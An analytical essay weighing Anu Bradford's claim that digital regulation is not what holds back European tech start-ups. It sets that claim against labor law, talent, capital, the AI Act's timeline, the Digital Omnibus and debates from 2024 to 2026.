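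Bradford has much weaker data on immigrant founders in Europe. One study found that fewer than 13% of European unicorns had a founder from an ethnic minority, but she acknowledges that ethnicity is a poor measure of immigration. Data on inventors allow a fairer comparison. From 1991 to 2010, foreign nationals made up 7% of resident inventors in the US and less than 2.5% in twelve European countries.

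Bradford attributes Europe's lag partly to the absence of a "proactive" immigration policy, but her most famous examples give that explanation little support. Steve Jobs, whose biological father was Syrian, was born in California, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin came to the US from the Soviet Union as a child, so neither entered on a visa for skilled workers. The Irish brothers who founded Stripe are a better example, since they went to the US for college and started their company in San Francisco. But they may have stayed for the investors and the large market, in which case the US advantage in talent is partly a result of the other causes Bradford names.

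Pay is another attraction. Start-ups that cannot afford high salaries often give employees stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The venture capital firm Index Ventures found in 2017 that stock-option rules in more than three-quarters of EU countries were worse than American ones, and that American start-ups gave employees up to 20% of their equity, about twice the European share. European start-ups have since raised their share to between 15% and 17%, according to a report Bradford cites. The Commission's EU Inc. proposal included a common stock-option scheme, but EconoTimes reports that the Council's version would limit the scheme's tax rules to firms with fewer than 750 staff and a yearly turnover of up to €150 million.

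In 2021 the EU reformed its Blue Card, a work permit for skilled migrants, by changing the salary thresholds and making it easier for their families to join them. In May 2025 the Commission announced €500 million to attract researchers. The Trump administration, by contrast, canceled or froze many research grants that year, and in September the president imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If Bradford is right about talent, American measures like these should eventually weaken the country's start-ups, even without new digital regulation.

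### Labor law as a fifth cause

Bradford's draft treats labor law as a secondary factor. In her later summary for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, she lists inflexible labor markets as a fifth cause and adds labor reform to her advice for the EU. American firms can dismiss workers more easily than European firms can when a project fails or a new technology appears. She cites an article by Yann Coatanlem, who, together with Olivier Coste, has argued that the cost of dismissals discourages European companies from risky innovation.

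Suppose a company spends €10 million on each of ten risky projects. Eight fail and two return €60 million each, leaving a profit of €20 million before the cost of dismissals. If dismissals cost €1 million per failed project, the company still earns €12 million. If they cost €4 million per project, it loses €12 million. Dismissal costs matter much less to a company whose projects rarely fail, so they could push companies toward safer work.

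Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, whom Bradford cites on firms' reluctance to grow, provide more direct evidence that labor law affects innovation. Many French labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Using administrative data on French firms, they found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below that threshold. Firms just below it also innovated less in response to new demand, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules. They fitted a model to these data and estimated that the rules reduce total innovation in France by 5% to 6%.

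The loss was almost entirely in incremental innovation. This weakens the study's support for Bradford's fifth cause, because she is trying to explain why Europe lacks companies built on radical innovations. The study also measures the effect of a size threshold and provides little evidence about what large companies pay to dismiss workers.

### Causes that are themselves regulation

Most of these causes are themselves laws, such as VAT codes, limits on pension funds, insolvency statutes, visa rules and protections against dismissal. Someone who thinks Europe regulates too much could therefore accept nearly all of Bradford's evidence without changing their mind. Her argument shows at most that digital regulation is not to blame, and she herself urges the EU to rethink many of its other laws.

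Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag could support adding some rules as well as removing others. She counts California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, among America's advantages, and this policy restricts what companies may agree with their workers. Lenient bankruptcy law restricts what creditors may collect, and a single VAT system would require more EU legislation.

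Digital regulation is also less distinct from her other causes than her argument requires. Several of her examples of a divided market fit her own broad definition of digital regulation, including national duties on video services, French requirements for software updates and uneven application of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. She blames the differences between these rules more than their strictness, but both add to a start-up's costs.

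Digital rules may make some of Bradford's other causes worse. Jia, Jin and Wagman's study of venture investment after the GDPR is the clearest sign that a privacy law can affect the supply of capital. The possibility of a large fine also makes starting a business riskier, which matters more where founders already fear bankruptcy. These effects cannot explain how the gap began, since Europe already had far less institutional venture capital in the 1990s, before the EU passed most of its digital laws. But because digital regulation can do some of its harm through the other causes, attributing all the effects of scarce capital to Europe's financial system would understate that harm.

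## The argument in disputes over the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Bradford is more tentative about how AI rules affect innovation than about the effects of privacy or antitrust law. In the published article, she writes that it is "too early to draw any definitive conclusions." The AI Act had entered into force on August 1, 2024, two months before the article came out, but none of its duties applied yet, and she still refers to it as a proposal in places.

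Bradford accepts that AI rules, like other digital rules, bring compliance costs. Regulators also understand complex, fast-changing AI systems less well than developers do, so they may write rules that are badly designed or hard to follow. And a developer whose model breaks European rules may have to retrain it for Europe without the offending data, which could make the European version worse. She answers that some developers may build one model to the European standard and sell it everywhere, though she does not expect all to. She doesn't discuss the possibility that a developer will keep a product out of Europe.

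On the other side, Bradford repeats her argument that one EU law is simpler than 27 national ones. The AI Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision before they sell it. These could reduce the risk for small companies in particular.

Bradford also reports the Commission's argument that mistrust slows the adoption of AI, so rules that make AI safer will help firms sell it. Consumers have not behaved that way so far, since ChatGPT became hugely popular before any part of the AI Act applied. The argument is more plausible for hospitals, banks and employers, which have more to lose from a faulty system and buy many of the products that the act regulates most heavily. Bradford adds that OpenAI's chief technology officer called for regulation in 2023, and that many technologists wanted a pause in training the largest models. Their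 fear of harm is a reason to regulate AI, but not evidence that regulation would increase innovation.

### Draghi's report and Vance's speech

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He agreed with Bradford that Europe had a weak technology sector and a fragmented market, but he also argued that the EU's regulatory stance toward technology companies hampers innovation (as reported in Sánchez de la Cruz, 2025, *Europe’s TechReg Paradox*). Draghi counted "around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators" across the member states. He warned that large companies, often from outside the EU, can absorb the cost of complying, while young ones may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

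Draghi's criticism of EU regulation contradicts Bradford's statement that digital regulation "is not where the problem lies". But his count of 270 regulators is a poor measure of how much the laws cost, and it averages ten for each of the 27 countries. The number is high partly because each country has its own authorities, a sign of the divided market that Bradford also blames. Draghi also found that 40 of the 147 unicorns founded in the EU had moved abroad, mostly to the United States. They may have left for investors and customers as much as for lighter rules.

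Vice President Vance made the trade-off argument more bluntly at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and complained that the GDPR burdened small firms with endless legal costs. Research on the GDPR partly supports his complaint about costs. His warning about AI was a prediction, and he offered no evidence from the AI Act, whose first prohibitions had taken effect only that month.

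### The House hearing of May 2025

Bradford's article also came up in a debate over American AI rules. On May 21, 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI regulation while the House was considering a budget bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. The subcommittee's Democratic minority included the article in its list of documents for the record. The list names the members who submitted three other documents but not the one who submitted hers, and it does not show that any member relied on the article. The House passed the bill the next day, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

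Most of the majority's documents came from business groups. In one letter, the founders of AI start-ups supported the ban on state AI laws because states had proposed more than 600 AI bills in 2025 alone. The founders wanted Congress to write consistent national standards instead. Bradford makes a similar case for common EU laws. Her argument supports a single federal law, but not a ban on state laws before Congress has put anything in their place.

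Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, urged Congress not to import the AI Act. It cited an EU-funded estimate that the act would cost a company well over $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year afterward, and a think tank's estimate of nearly $500,000 in initial costs. According to Engine, a start-up that has just raised its first funding has about $50,000 a month to spend. The lower initial cost would use up at least four months of that money, and the higher one nearly ten.

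Both estimates are forecasts from 2021, based on the Commission's newly proposed draft of the law. They are also a poor guide to a typical start-up's costs, because the act's most demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Costs near these estimates would still be a serious obstacle for a small company that sells such a system.

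### The think tanks' case against European rules

Sánchez de la Cruz wrote his paper in July 2025 for EPICENTER, a network of twelve free-market think tanks in Europe. He disputes the position Bradford defends but does not name her. He blames Europe's lag on excessive regulation, fragmentation and a risk-averse mindset, and Bradford would agree about the last two. He also wants more common EU rules, stronger enforcement at EU level and wider use of regulatory sandboxes.

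His evidence that digital rules do harm comes mostly from studies of the GDPR, including two that Bradford discusses. He offers only expectations about the AI Act, predicting that more than 30 national agencies will enforce it unevenly, as happened with the GDPR, and reporting critics' fears that it could slow development and drive investment away. He describes the act as "forthcoming", although it was already in force and its first prohibitions had applied for five months.

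His main example of successful deregulation is British Columbia, which had 383,000 regulatory requirements in 2001 and removed 37% of them within three years. The province's economy then grew faster than Canada's as a whole. Other things may have caused the growth, and comparing one province before and after a reform cannot rule them out. The reform also covered the whole economy, so Bradford could accept the example and still defend the GDPR.

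Jamison (2025) makes a narrower case in *Europe's Tech Strategy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He doesn't name Bradford either. He mainly complains that European laws contradict each other. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give researchers access to data, while the GDPR limits how they may share personal data. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made that access too difficult. TikTok replied that the two laws were in direct tension, and European privacy regulators were still consulting on 38-page draft guidance on how the two laws interact.

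The contradiction does burden the platforms, and Bradford doesn't address it in her general defense of EU rules. But Jamison gives no example of a European company that it held back. He attributes American success to capital markets, entrepreneurial culture and flexible regulation. Bradford also cites the first two, so they differ mainly over how much flexible regulation matters.

### The Digital Omnibus

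On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the new date would have depended on when technical standards and other support were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months.

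The European Commission presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. In *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), it set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. CIO Dive reports that the Commission expected the simplification measures to save businesses up to €5 billion by then. The savings would be welcome to the firms concerned, but they are tiny compared with the technology gap. Bradford notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together had revenue of more than $1 trillion in 2020 alone.

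According to Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025), the proposal followed pressure from large technology companies, though the Commission insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". But in EDRi's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return*, 133 civil society groups and unions called the plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Amnesty International urged the EU to enforce its existing laws properly instead. These groups objected mainly that people would lose protection, so they could oppose the package even if it increased innovation.

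The plan also went against Bradford's advice to keep the digital rules and reform other laws. But the delay had a practical reason that does not depend on the trade-off view. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties, but most of the standards did not exist. The Commission had requested them in May 2023. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

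Parliament approved the AI part of the package on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The final version replaced the Commission's flexible date with fixed ones. It also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery and banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The proposals on data and privacy moved more slowly, and the member states agreed their negotiating position only on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

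The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the main dates after these changes:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, and provisions on AI literacy |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
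| December 2, 2026 | The ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, and marking duties for older systems that generate content |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

As of December 2026, developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the act, while companies selling software to sort job applications have another year before the high-risk rules apply. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or require them to withdraw a model, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Member states have until August 2027 to get a regulatory sandbox running, so start-ups in some countries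 may still be waiting for the help that Bradford hoped would offset their costs.

Some critics thought the changes did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called them "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without correcting what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. A delay postpones compliance costs, but if the duties themselves deter founders, someone planning a product for 2028 has almost as much reason to hesitate as before.

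### Uncertainty as the main obstacle

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue instead that firms suffer more from not knowing what the rules are, or how regulators will apply them, than from the rules themselves. A firm that cannot recover its money if a project fails has good reason to wait until the law is clear. Like the other two commentaries, theirs does not mention Bradford, but it is much closer to her view. They call simple comparisons between Europe and the United States misleading and point to fragmented law and smaller venture capital markets in Europe.

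They cite a study of medical devices in the United States, which found that the first company to introduce a new kind of device spent about a third longer getting approval than those that followed. The delay shrank when regulators issued objective guidance. The rules stayed in place but became easier to predict, and the argument depends on this distinction between having rules and being unable to predict them. Some of their other evidence, including a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, is less closely related to digital regulation.

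The claim that uncertainty does more harm than regulation is harder to establish, because the studies cited for it measure different things in different industries. One study of 61 countries found that after the GDPR took effect, profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets. Profits fell further at small technology firms, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Some of that loss may reflect confusion about a new law, but some is probably the cost of complying with it. Legal certainty does not always help either, since a clear ban still keeps a product off the market.

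The Digital Omnibus could both reduce and increase uncertainty. Fixed dates are easier to plan around than a date that depends on unfinished standards. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the final text on July 24, to take effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early, while those that waited gained 16 months. Firms may now reasonably wonder whether the EU will move the date again.

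American companies face uncertainty too. In late 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think the order may itself disrupt innovation, since companies cannot tell which state laws will survive. The slogan that America innovates while Europe regulates leaves out both the state laws and the uncertainty caused by the federal attempt to stop them.

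### Measured effects and computing capacity

Nobody can yet measure how complying with the AI Act's most demanding rules affects companies, because those rules will not apply until December 2027, though forecasts of the act's costs are easy to find. The act could already have had some effects. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and investors may have avoided start-ups that they expected the high-risk rules to cover. To measure the effect on investment, researchers would have to compare those start-ups with similar ones outside the act's high-risk categories, before and after investors learned what the law would require.

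Two well-known delays to AI products in Europe involved laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features there because of the Digital Markets Act. The same month Meta postponed its AI assistant after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. Both companies had begun offering these products in the EU by spring 2025, Meta in a limited form. Digital regulation therefore delayed new technology for European users, but it is less clear that it hurt European developers, who had a few extra months without two powerful competitors.

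A shortage of computing capacity may be a bigger problem for those developers. Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, who note that people often blame strict regulation. The AI Act is an unlikely cause because it covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them, so a company cannot avoid it by building its data center in Texas.

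Bradford's four causes do not include Europe's shortage of computing capacity, though one of them, scarce capital, could explain part of it. She reports that American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones. The shortage also results partly from the technology gap, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest builders of data centers and Europe has no companies like them. High electricity prices, which her explanation does not cover, may also contribute.

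Computing capacity matters more for AI than it did for the companies in most of Bradford's examples. Amazon and Facebook could start with a few servers, but a company training a leading AI model needs enormous computing power before it has anything to sell. It can rent that power from an American cloud provider, so the 5% figure does not limit what Europeans can build, but renting it is still very expensive. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "AI Factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to European supercomputers, among the measures meant to accompany the law.
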